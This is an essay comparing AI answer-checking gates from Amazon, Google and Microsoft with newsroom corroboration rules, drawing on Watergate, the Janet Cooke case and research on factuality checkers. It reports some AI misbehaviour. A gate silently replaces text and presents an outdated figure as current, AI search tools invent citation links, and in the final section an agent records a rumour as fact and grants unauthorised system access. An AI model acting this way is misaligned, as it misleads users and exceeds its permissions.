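# Checking AI answers against references: lessons from newsroom verification rules

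## Corroboration gates and the newsroom rules they resemble

A corroboration gate is a step in an AI system that compares an answer with reference texts and determines what happens to the answer before a user sees it. Companies add gates because language models, the programs behind chatbots, write false statements as fluently as true ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer gates to business customers. Journalists faced much the same problem long before, when sources told them plausible things they had no way of being sure about. Newsrooms wrote rules for that situation, the best known of which is the two-source rule, under which a reporter doesn't print what only one person has said. Those rules have a long public record of successes and failures, which gates mostly lack.

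Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the film *Titanic*, and the model drafts three sentences: James Cameron directed it, Brad Pitt starred in it, and the crew shot most of it in Mexico. Each sentence is a claim, a statement that can be true or false by itself. Before the user sees the draft, a gate checks its claims against a reference corpus, a body of texts such as an encyclopedia, a news archive or a few web pages. In this example, the corpus is one encyclopedia paragraph, used as sample text in *Check grounding with RAG*, Google Cloud's manual for its checking service. The paragraph lists Cameron as director and Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars, but contains nothing about where the film was shot.

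A claim counts as supported if a text in the corpus states or implies it, whether or not it is true. The Cameron claim is supported. The Pitt and Mexico claims are not, although the Mexico claim is true and the Pitt claim is false. The Mexico claim lacks support because coverage, the share of questions on which the corpus has anything relevant, is incomplete. The paragraph addresses who directed the film and who starred in it but not where it was shot, so it covers two of the three questions.

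A gate can filter, replace, or attribute an unsupported claim. Filtering withholds the claim, so the user sees neither the Pitt claim nor the Mexico claim. Replacing substitutes the reference's version, which changes Pitt to DiCaprio but doesn't work for Mexico, because the reference has no alternative. Attributing releases the claim with its source and status named, so the user reads the Mexico claim along with a note that the encyclopedia doesn't support it.

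### Gates on the market

*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a manual page for Amazon's Bedrock service, describes a filter that takes a reference text, the user's question and the model's response, and gives the response two scores. The grounding score measures how well the response follows from the reference text, and any new information lowers it. The relevance score measures whether the response addresses the question. Suppose the reference text gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The response "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, while "The capital of UK is London" passes on grounding but fails on relevance.

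The operator sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99 (AWS doesn't allow 1, which would block everything). If both minimums are 0.7, the value AWS uses as its example, the service blocks any response that scores lower on either one and shows the user a message the operator wrote in advance. It blocks the whole response, so one bad sentence can keep the user from seeing several good ones. An operator who finds that too blunt can have the service report what it detects without blocking anything.

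The strictness of the check also depends on its tier. On the default tier, which AWS calls Classic, reasonable inferences and even conversational phrasing lower the grounding score because the reference text doesn't state them. The Standard tier is more tolerant of reasoning. On both tiers, when the operator supplies several reference texts, the check evaluates them together and doesn't count sources, so a sentence in one document supports an answer as well as the same sentence in ten. An operator who wanted a two-source rule would have to build it, perhaps by running the check once for each text.

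Microsoft has a gate, still in preview, that replaces text that conflicts with a source document. In one example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a draft summary gives a patient's name as Kevin, and the gate changes it to Jane to match the source. That seems fine as long as the document is right. In another example, someone asks for the current interest rate and the draft answer is 5%. The source gives the rate as 4.5% as of July 2024, but the corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%", omits the date. Anyone who asks after July 2024 gets an old figure presented as current, with no indication of where it came from. Microsoft tells customers in fast-moving fields like finance to use the most recent sources, which leaves the problem to them.

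Google's service is the closest of the three to attribution. It splits an answer into claims, scores the answer's support from 0 to 1, and returns for each claim the passages that back it, with a default citation threshold of 0.6. Google Cloud treats a whole sentence as one claim, which is coarser than the definition above. The sample sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation at all, although half of it is true. In another of the manual's samples, the claim that *Titanic* came out in 1997 has a citation to a passage that doesn't contain the year. (The other sample passage does contain it, so this may be a slip in the manual.)

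### Which kind of checking a gate resembles

"Fact-checking" covers at least three jobs in journalism. A reporter gathering a story follows a sourcing rule, which sets how many people, and of what kind, have to back a statement before it goes in. A magazine checker verifies each fact in a finished draft again by going back to notes, documents and the people in the piece. A fact-checking organisation, such as PolitiFact in the United States or Full Fact in Britain, picks out claims that politicians and others have made in public and issues a verdict on them.

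Like a magazine checker, a gate receives a finished text, ideally splits it into statements, and checks it before publication. Its pass mark is closer to the reporter's rule, which sets a minimum of backing below which nothing is published. Unlike a gate, which has only its corpus, a magazine checker who finds nothing in the files can phone the person and ask, which is what makes checkers so effective.

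*The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, by the American journalists Kovach and Rosenstiel, gives the best-known statement of what the three jobs have in common. They argue that people have misunderstood objectivity, which required reporters to test information in a consistent and transparent way so that bias would do less damage, not to be free of bias. In their words, "the method is objective, not the journalist". A gate is attractive for the same reason, since people don't have to trust the model if they can trust the test. But a gate can follow only some of Kovach and Rosenstiel's five precepts. "Never add anything that was not there" is very nearly Amazon's definition of grounding. An operator could be transparent about its methods through attribution, but not if it replaces answers silently. A system that only compares texts cannot rely on its own original reporting.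 The other two precepts are never to deceive the audience and to exercise humility. Chatbots write in the neutral voice of news by default, and Kovach and Rosenstiel warn that without verification this voice is a veneer over something hollow.

### What the written rules ask for

The American public broadcaster PBS comes closest to the two-source rule as people popularly remember it. As a general rule, PBS's *Accuracy* asks for at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before a producer includes breaking news or controversial assertions. "Independent" means, roughly, that the sources did not get the claim from each other. For everything else, PBS wants producers to be able to identify a source for each fact they assert and explain why that source is reliable. It also tells them never to assume that generative AI output is accurate.

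Other newsrooms are looser about the number. Reuters' *Standards & Values* says two or more sources are better than one, but only as a default. In exceptional cases, the news agency will run a story from a single anonymous source if the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and only after a special authorisation procedure. AP, the American news agency, routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material, plus a manager's approval. *Sourcing text and pictures*, an older in-house guide for the BBC's news website that became an exhibit in the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, opens with two independent sources as the basic rule and includes exceptions in the same sentence.

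That BBC guide is the nearest of these to a gate, because the web desk worked largely from other people's text, typically wire services and monitoring reports. Whether a second source is needed depends heavily on whose text it is. A BBC correspondent's report is enough on its own, as is an AP report of a White House statement. But if the Press Association, Britain's domestic agency, seems to have taken a story from a local newspaper, someone must first confirm the facts or get more quotes.

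Esther Enkin, then executive editor of CBC News in Canada, reviewed the codes of several major news organisations and found them imprecise about the two-source rule. Enkin's explanation was partly cynical, that competition is vicious and in the age of blogs the two sources may be two other blogs. Enkin also explained that sourcing is a judgment call that depends on the value of the information, what other corroboration exists and how good the source is. Requiring a fixed number of sources would therefore lead to many wrong decisions.

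The codes instead make the number of sources required depend on other factors, including the stakes. Enkin wants a second eyewitness for a car accident as much as for a major fraud, but the higher the stakes, the more a reporter needs the whole story from more than one source. PBS applies its two-source rule to controversial and breaking claims. AWS similarly advises operators that a customer-facing finance application may need a high threshold because it has less tolerance for inaccurate content.

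A second condition is how the source knows. Under AP's older statement of news values, in a version archived in 2009, reporters should ask an anonymous source how they know the information is accurate, and hold stories while trying to reach additional sources. AP also allowed a single source in rare cases. News Literacy Matters, a teaching site at the City University of New York, quotes the full exception, which applies when an authoritative figure provides information "so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy". The authority requirement is sensible, but relying on detail is more dangerous than it looks, as the *Washington Post* found out in 1981. Motive also matters, because a source close to the facts can still have strong reasons to distort them. Enkin's example is *New York Times* reporter Judith Miller, whose source on weapons of mass destruction before the Iraq war was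 heavily invested in regime change.

Reuters prefers named sources because they are responsible for what they say, though the agency remains liable as well. When a source is unnamed, Reuters alone is responsible for accuracy. This explains why all of these codes require more sources and more senior approval when a source is anonymous. A source who has nothing to lose by being wrong is weaker evidence. Passages in a reference corpus may also lack a named author, but none of the three commercial gates lowers its score for unsigned text.

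Reuters also tells reporters who pursue stories on their own initiative to try to disprove them as well as prove them. Counting sources adds up only the evidence in favour of a story. Trying to disprove a story means looking where contrary evidence would be, which a gate does not do if it searches for supporting passages and stops when it finds one.

When newsrooms lack a second source, they often publish anyway and name the one they have. AP requires attribution for any disputable fact that its own staff did not witness, gather or confirm, and wants it in the same sentence as the fact. The BBC guide allows a single source for breaking news if the attribution is clear and the story makes plain that there is no confirmation; "reportedly" is not enough. Under the same guide, editors reporting the size of a demonstration are to give both the organisers' figure and the police's, and attribute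 each. Enkin says that if you have to go with one source, it is much better to name it. This common fallback is equivalent to attribution by a gate. Newsrooms also have an equivalent of filtering, which is to hold the story. BBC editors were to hold a Press Association story that seemed to contradict a BBC outlet until they had checked further. None of the codes recommends Microsoft's approach to a contradiction, which is to substitute the other version without telling the reader.

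### Watergate

The two-source rule became famous through Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein's *Washington Post* coverage of Watergate, the scandal that forced Richard Nixon from the American presidency in 1974. TIME's *Woodstein Meets Deep Throat* reports that the pair checked every new fact against at least two sources. It is less clear whether the *Post* had an actual rule. Matt J. Duffy's *Anonymous Sources* (2014), a history of how journalists have treated unnamed sources, notes that Barry Sussman, the editor who ran the coverage, did not remember one. Sussman said they always tried to corroborate their reporting but had no fixed requirement.

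Their most famous source was Deep Throat, whose name Woodward kept even from his editors and who was revealed in 2005 to be Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI. In Nieman Reports' *The Fiction of Janet Cooke and the Pulitzer Prize Surprise* (1981), Clark Mollenhoff, a journalism professor who had written a book on investigative reporting, argued that Deep Throat was nearly worthless as a second source. By Woodward's account, he told Deep Throat what he already had, and Deep Throat volunteered no facts but indicated whether he was right or wrong, hot or cold. Mollenhoff pointed out that police instead withhold what they know and make the informant supply physical details that they can test against other evidence. An informant who only has to nod may be guessing, showing off or trying to be helpful. A reporter could add three more sources this way and have no more evidence than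 at the start. Mollenhoff preferred one direct witness with a good record and no personal stake to five people passing on hearsay, and called any two-source rule "nonsense" without a sound standard for weighing the source.

(On this one point a gate has an advantage over Woodward. A text that someone wrote before the question came up can't be led by the questioner.)

Sussman (2005), in *Why Deep Throat was an unimportant source and other reflections on Watergate*, agrees about Deep Throat. Sussman recalls that Deep Throat helped once in the main period of the coverage, in October 1972, when he confirmed a story about the political saboteur Donald Segretti that Bernstein had worked on for about ten days and had already established. The story that Sussman thinks mattered most began in Miami, where an investigator for the local prosecutor let Bernstein see the bank records of one of the burglars.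 They included a $25,000 check from Kenneth Dahlberg. Woodward telephoned Dahlberg, who confirmed that the check was his, that he raised funds for Nixon and that he had given the check to a chief of the campaign's finance committee. The reporters had reached the bank records and Dahlberg separately, and the two sources agreed and each supplied something the other lacked. The FBI had known about the money for weeks, but Deep Throat had not mentioned it.

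Sussman is not a neutral witness, because the essay is partly about who deserves the credit. There is contrary evidence in Washingtonian's *Findings on the Origins of Deep Throat’s Information*, which summarises Philip Mellinger's analysis of 46 topics on which Felt gave Woodward information. The first is from June 19, 1972, two days after the arrests, when Felt told Woodward that Howard Hunt, a White House consultant, was "definitely involved". That is hard to reconcile with Sussman's count of one. It is less damaging to Mollenhoff's argument, because Felt was again confirming something the paper already had. A *Post* police reporter had found Hunt's name in the burglars' address books the day before.

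The *Post*'s worst error in the affair came on a story that had more than enough sources. On October 25, 1972, it reported that Hugh Sloan, the former campaign treasurer, had testified to a grand jury that H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, was among five people with access to a secret fund; the catalogue entry for *Uncaptioned cartoon about Nixon campaign slush fund* gives the outline. *All the President's Men*, the reporters' book, describes the last minutes before the deadline in a passage that Daily Kos' *The hazards of journalism* reprints. Four editors had agreed to run the story, but one of them, Howard Simons, said he would feel more comfortable with a fourth source. Bernstein telephoned a lawyer at the Justice Department and asked about Haldeman, but the lawyer would not say. Bernstein then said that the paper had the story from three sources and knew Sloan had told the grand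 jury, and asked only for a warning if there was any reason to hold off. Mollenhoff objected to exactly this technique, in which the reporter supplies the claim and lets the source answer with silence.

The next morning a television reporter put the story to the witness, who denied it. Ben Bradlee, the *Post*'s executive editor, explained the mistake years later in an interview for the Academy of Achievement. The fund was real, and larger than the paper had reported. The story was wrong to say that the witness had told the grand jury about it, because the prosecutors had never asked. TIME attributes the error to a hasty conversation with Sloan that the reporters misunderstood.

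The story contained at least two claims, one about a fund and one about testimony, but the reporters counted sources for the story as a whole. Good evidence for the fund made the testimony look solid as well. A fourth or fifth source of the same kind would probably not have helped. The reporters needed to check the testimony separately, by asking who was in a position to know about it and whether those people had plainly confirmed it. Any gate that scores a sentence or a whole response at once has the same problem, because support for one claim can make another look supported.

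### Janet Cooke's invented addict

In the Haldeman case, people at least ran the check. On September 28, 1980, the *Post* ran Janet Cooke's "Jimmy's World", a portrait of an eight-year-old heroin addict in Washington, on its front page. The story won a Pulitzer Prize the following April, but the boy did not exist. Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists' *Janet Cooke’s World* (2019) describes Cooke as the only reporter ever forced to return the prize. Bill Green (1981) reconstructed the affair within days in *THE PLAYERS*. He was the paper's ombudsman, an in-house critic over whom the editors had no authority.

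Cooke's first memo on the boy ran to thirteen and a half pages. It included the colours of his shirt, the length of the sofa, the plastic on the furniture and the rubber tree plant. Milton Coleman, the city editor, found it convincing, and it never occurred to him that Cooke could have made it up. The memo would have counted as a strong source under AP's later wording about information too detailed to doubt. But a fabricator or a language model can easily invent such details.

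Coleman had promised Cooke confidentiality for her sources and did not ask for the mother's name or the street address. No other editor asked who the boy was. The memo contained a first name, and Cooke told Coleman the school and the general neighbourhood, which led to newsroom gossip that Coleman knew the child's identity. Coleman was relying on the editors above him to catch anything he missed, so several people passed the story believing somebody else had checked it. Woodward, who by then ran the metropolitan staff, separated stories that might libel someone or allege a crime from all the others. Nobody in "Jimmy's World" was identified, so nobody could sue, and it went in with the others. His rule matched scrutiny to legal risk, which was the wrong measure of what was at stake. The paper's lawyer suggested changing "Atlanta" to "the South" and dropping a mention of public housing, since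 either detail might let someone trace the family, but both changes also made the story harder to check.

All the corroboration was for related claims. Coleman asked someone knowledgeable whether addicts inject heroin the way the story described, and was told they do. The story quoted officials on the city's drug problem, but none of them said anything specific about an eight-year-old, which Mollenhoff thought should have raised questions at once. After publication, a doctor wrote to the paper that American cities were full of Jimmys, which reassured Woodward. The mayor announced that the city knew the boy and was treating him, which reassured Bradlee and Simons but proved to be wrong. There may well have been other such children, but none of this was evidence for this one. One of AWS's test cases involves the same confusion on a smaller scale. The source gives 23.99% as the charge for late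 credit card payments, and the response gives it as the card's transaction charge. A working gate should reject the response even though the number appears in the source.

People brought the paper evidence against the story. Police searched the city for seventeen days and found nobody. Courtland Milloy, a reporter, drove around with Cooke for seven hours looking for another child like Jimmy, and noticed that she could not point out the house and did not seem to know the area. Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, Cooke's first editor at the paper, told Coleman she had never believed the story. Coleman and Woodward suspected professional jealousy. When Simons proposed that Coleman go with Cooke to find the boy, Cooke said the family had moved to Baltimore. Simons had misgivings by then, but only a hunch. "How do you prove a negative?" he said. Following Reuters' advice to try to disprove a story would have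 meant sending someone to the boy's address before publication. If Cooke had refused to give the address, her refusal would have been informative.

Mollenhoff called Cooke's fiction the natural and inevitable consequence of the Deep Throat myth. That seems too strong, because the *Post*'s editors ran the story about Jimmy with no second source, not even a dubious one, because they trusted a reporter. Still, Woodward told Green that under attack the paper "went into our Watergate mode", protecting the source and backing the reporter. But Sussman insists that in the actual Watergate coverage the editors routinely knew who the confidential sources were. Deep Throat was an exception, he argues, only because so little depended on him. If he is right, the paper was imitating the legend of Watergate and had dropped the safeguard of editors knowing who the sources were.

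The remedy people proposed was more about editors' responsibility than the number of sources. An editorial of April 17, 1981, quoted in WNYC Studios' *Janet Cooke's Legacy*, held that editors who ask who is behind a story must get an answer, and must be able to assure the public or a court that they have one. In 2005, after *Newsweek* retracted an anonymously sourced item about Guantanamo, the Sun Journal reported that many papers required a second source for anonymous information, and that many also required at least one senior editor to know the source's name.

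### What happened to the rule

Duffy's history, which draws on about a century of journalism textbooks, guidebooks, trade press and codes of ethics, suggests that the written norm moved away from corroboration. Early writers scorned unnamed attribution, but it gained acceptance over time, and the norms for using it settled only in the late 2000s, after a run of scandals. Over the same period, guidelines and textbooks came to put less stress on independently verifying what an unnamed source said.

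This finding describes journalists' written guidance, and practice may have differed. Duffy found that textbooks more often describe what journalists commonly do than what they ought to do, so a weaker rule in the books could reflect less checking in newsrooms, or just a change in how people write textbooks. An earlier study by Duffy and Ann Williams of 1,283 front-page articles from six years between 1958 and 2008 found that the use of unnamed sources had fallen from its peak in the 1960s and 1970s. Newspapers may have been relying on such sources less even as the books grew more relaxed about checking them. An engineer looking to journalism for a fixed two-source rule to copy will find that PBS still asks for two sources in certain cases, but that most of the profession's written guidance leaves the number to an editor.

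## Supported by a source and true: two different properties

The *Washington Post*'s Haldeman story had more sources than any newsroom code requires, but it was still wrong about the testimony. A corroboration check can fail in the same way, because a source can support a false claim.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines support more exactly than most. A passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The paper's sample passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to November 1968. The passage supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age, because a reader can work it out from the two dates.

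The test only works on a sentence that makes sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails too, because it was true for only one year and the reader can't tell which year the writer means. Even a complete sentence may need a date. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now, so Rashkin and colleagues define support for a sentence at a particular time.

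Someone also has to decide how sure the reader must be that a source supports a claim. Suppose a passage gives the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer claims that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to count the claim as supported, the reader has to know that these three films are the whole trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. AWS's two tiers set different standards for this, one strict about inferences and one more tolerant.

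Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the definition and treat the quality of the source as a separate measurement. A claim can therefore be supported or unsupported, and either true or false, which gives four combinations. The Harrison claim fills one cell of the table below. The other three examples come from *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which compared biographies written by chatbots with Wikipedia.

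| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives both dates. | The film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia states this, but he won one. |
| Not supported | Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's article on Arbore leaves this out. | Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023. Wikipedia gives November 2020. |

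A gate that releases supported claims and stops the rest handles the Harrison and Teixeira claims correctly. It wrongly releases the *Kick* claim, which is a shared error, meaning that the model and the reference make the same false statement, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. It also wrongly stops the Arbore claim, which is a false block, meaning a true claim that a gate withholds or alters.

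Checking the Arbore claim against a different corpus could move it to a different cell, but the claim would be just as true. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper lists him, so a checker that searched all of Wikipedia would find support, while one that read only his own article would not. The human annotators marked the claim as unsupported, which Min and colleagues count as a mistake.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

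Most automatic checkers descend from two older systems, FActScore from 2023 and SAFE from 2024. For FActScore, Min and colleagues asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers broke every biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and other freelancers looked up each fact in the English Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. The ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieved Wikipedia passages and had a language model judge each fact against them.

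SAFE replaced the freelancers and the fixed encyclopedia with a language model and Google search. As *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes the procedure, the model runs up to five rounds of searches on each fact, then decides whether the results support it, contradict it or are irrelevant to it. Later systems mostly refine this procedure. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors, one of which trains a single model to extract and verify claims in roughly one pass.

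The usual procedure has five steps, and each of them can spoil the result.

The checker first splits the answer into claims. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so a single verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" on such a sentence is partly wrong. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third, which is much the same fault as in the Haldeman story. But splitting has its own problem, because the claims it produces can vary between runs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

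Next, the checker rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, for example by adding Harrison's name and the album to "he was 25". *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out that without this step, a false claim can look true when taken out of its paragraph. If an answer gives one John Smith the career of another, each separate fact is still true of some John Smith. But *DnDScore* (2024) warns that each added detail makes it less clear which part of the claim needs checking. It therefore gives the checker both versions, the short claim to judge and the long one for context, which changes some of the verdicts.

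When a checker searches for evidence, the search results are in practice its reference corpus. VeriScore reads ten web results per claim. When Amatya and colleagues gave it the subject's Wikipedia article instead, the supported share of claims in the same longer biographies fell by about twenty points, although the truth of the claims had not changed. Passages from the article backed only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had backed.

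The fourth step is the verdict. The natural labels are supported, refuted and not enough information, but FActScore combines the last two as "not supported". Min and colleagues examined 30 facts with that label from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from the page where one would expect them. For example, Wikipedia didn't connect the actress Julia Faye with the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, and didn't mention the actor Kang Ji-hwan giving money to charity. Min and colleagues treat such facts as errors, reasoning that Wikipedia would have included them if they were true. That reasoning seems fair for a notable film role but much weaker for charitable donations. The remaining ten were mostly annotators' mistakes and opinions that Perplexity had copied from Wikipedia.

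Researchers still use the two-way label. A grading prompt in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tells the model to answer "No" both when the context contradicts a claim and when the context doesn't contain it. Combining these cases may not matter much for a score. It matters for a gate, because the gate can replace a claim the context contradicts but not one the context doesn't contain.

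Amatya and colleagues measured how often VeriScore's verdicts are right. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A gate with that accuracy would seldom release an unsupported claim, but about a third of the claims it blocked would be supported.

Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. *DeepFact* (2026) applies a strict rule to most of the checkers it compares. A sentence is contradictory if any of its claims is contradicted, inconclusive if none is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive, and supported otherwise. Research scores usually take an average instead, which favours a model that makes few claims. To correct for this, SAFE sets a number K of supported facts that a full answer should contain, and combines precision, P = S/T, with recall,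 R = min(1, S/K), in the score 2PR/(P + R). Suppose an answer makes 10 claims (T), 8 of them are supported (S), and K is 20. Then P is 0.8, R is 0.4 and the score is only 0.53. This method penalises short answers but rewards padding, since a supported claim counts even when it is irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues discounted irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every model that gave long answers.

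### Where checkers go wrong now

A checker that gives a wrong verdict may have missed the evidence, or had it and misjudged it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) separates the two. The study's checker has a retrieval stage, which finds passages, and a search-control stage, which decides what to ask and whether to ask again. It then selects at most eight passages, and a language model reads them and gives a verdict. Fixed rules then check the verdict and change it to "not enough information" if the verdict fails.

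They ran the checker on 293 claims from three public test sets, using a small open model with 9 billion parameters. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims about topics in Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. In the first round, they made searching almost trivial by filling the document stores with only the evidence that the test sets' annotators had picked out. The annotators had picked out evidence for 228 of the claims, and one simple search found all of it for 226.

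The checker still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of the 62 it had the complete reference evidence in view. Better searching could not have prevented those 56 errors. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried more elaborate searches, with follow-up questions and step-by-step plans, but these used two to nine times as many model calls and did not consistently improve the results.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. The model wrote that the passage refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. The final answer was wrong even though the search and the reading had both worked. The team found this kind of contradiction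 between a model's reading of the passages and its verdict in eight of the ten models it compared on fixed evidence.

The rule detected a real inconsistency, but it could only abstain. Deriving the verdict from the model's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer in all five cases of this kind. Across the 293 claims, validation changed 24 verdicts. Ten changes made a right verdict wrong, five corrected a wrong one, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with another.

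Most of the harm came from a rule that sounds like good journalism. If a claim contains a reporting verb such as "said" or "declared", the evidence must establish who said what and when. The rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It was triggered by a claim that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by a certain date, and by a claim about Nigerian revenue going to "states", which was misclassified as a verb. Pavlíček and colleagues concede that this is a defect to repair, but they don't recommend dropping validation. They argue that a safeguard has its own error rate, which people can see only if they record the verdicts before and after applying it.

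In the second round, they replaced the small stores with full ones: all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages, and 72,768 archived web documents for the AVeriTeC claims. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The pattern of errors also changed.

| Errors on claims with reference evidence | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
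| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence found, then dropped at selection | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in view, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With full stores, finding the evidence became the larger problem. The comparison is imperfect because, for AVeriTeC in the full stores, the team counted a cited page as delivered if any passage from it arrived, even if it wasn't the relevant one. Validation still made more harmful changes (20) than beneficial ones (six).

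The result on the Wikipedia claims matters more for gates. On claims with reference evidence, the checker made 27 errors with either kind of store. Nearly all the loss with the full stores was on the 65 claims for which the right verdict was "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these right with the small stores and 14 with the full ones. The small stores had no passage on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims, and the checker got only one of those 39 wrong. When it had pages on the right subject that didn't settle the claim, it usually gave a definite verdict anyway. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, since the team didn't check whether the passages supported them. Even so, this looks a lot like what happened at the *Post*, where editors were reassured by experts who confirmed that child addicts exist.

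These results come from fairly small models and from claims the team had already used while developing the system. The strongest commercial models may well read evidence better, but size alone didn't help within the range tested. Given identical passages, the models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on more of the claims that had a definite answer than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

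### Right answers with links that don't back them

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are probably the most widely read AI answers with sources. The AI startup Oumi tested them at the request of the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the summaries, and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

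*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, reports that the second pair of figures comes from only the 158 queries for which Oumi could collect usable answers and citations from both versions. The figures are shares of all answers, not just the correct ones. Among correct answers alone, the rise is from about 42% to 60%. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance even with 158 queries, but those queries may not be typical. The evidence for the level is stronger than the evidence for the rise, because it includes a larger sample of 1,609 Gemini 3 answers, of which 91% were correct but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

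Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions here because Oumi applied them to different things. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, but it counted as fully supported only if the links backed every claim in it, so one unsupported aside was enough to fail. Support was also a poor indicator of whether an answer was correct. By Webb's figures, the links backed about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones.

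Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". The study used questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of over 4,000 hard factual questions. Google objects that some of the set's official answers are wrong and that the questions don't resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of the same accuracy on Google's own corrected version of the set. This answers the first objection reasonably well but doesn't address the second. The Decoder adds that OpenAI picked questions that at least one model had failed, which raises error rates.

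Another weakness is that Oumi judged support with its own AI model, HallOumi++. Webb's article advertises the platform on which customers can build similar models, so the company benefits from a finding that people need such checks. People at Oumi verified a sample by hand, but Webb mentions only 25 overviews that they checked for support. Oumi also compared each answer only with the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to. It concedes that Gemini may have drawn on other text. If so, some "unsupported" claims had a source, but the user couldn't see it or use it to check the answer.

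Some of the errors the *Times* found are the kind Pavlíček and colleagues describe. When asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the right site, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported no record of his induction. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the wrong river.

Sometimes the link is wrong. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The 1,600 queries were easy, since pasting any of the excerpts into an ordinary Google search returned the original within the first three results. eWeek reports that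 the tools gave incorrect or misleading answers more than 60% of the time, with Perplexity at 37% and Grok 3 at 94%. The tools also invented links or linked to copies of an article on other sites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones, and a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

These tools have all changed since, so the percentages are out of date. The test measured whether a tool can identify where a passage came from, which is narrower than support, but a gate that attributes claims depends on that ability. The presence of a link is also a weak sign of support. In Min and colleagues' 2023 data, Perplexity attached citations to 36% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 38% of those it didn't.

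### Hearsay restated as fact

A claim can match its source in every detail and still mislead if the source presented it as a rumour. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that keeps notes on its conversations. Someone tells it that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The agent's memory records as fact that Alice became an administrator on August 3, 2026. The agent later reads this note and gives Alice access to systems she has no right to use.

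Kwon calls this factwashing and argues that measures of factuality miss it because the claim itself is still there. By Rashkin and colleagues' test, a careful reader should object, because in the source somebody only *said* that Alice was promoted. Models often miss this difference. Kwon gave two of Anthropic's Claude models pairs of source and stored note, and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. Of 20 misleading notes from a real memory system, the smaller model missed 14 and the larger one missed 10. Their usual explanation was that the note preserved the core fact.

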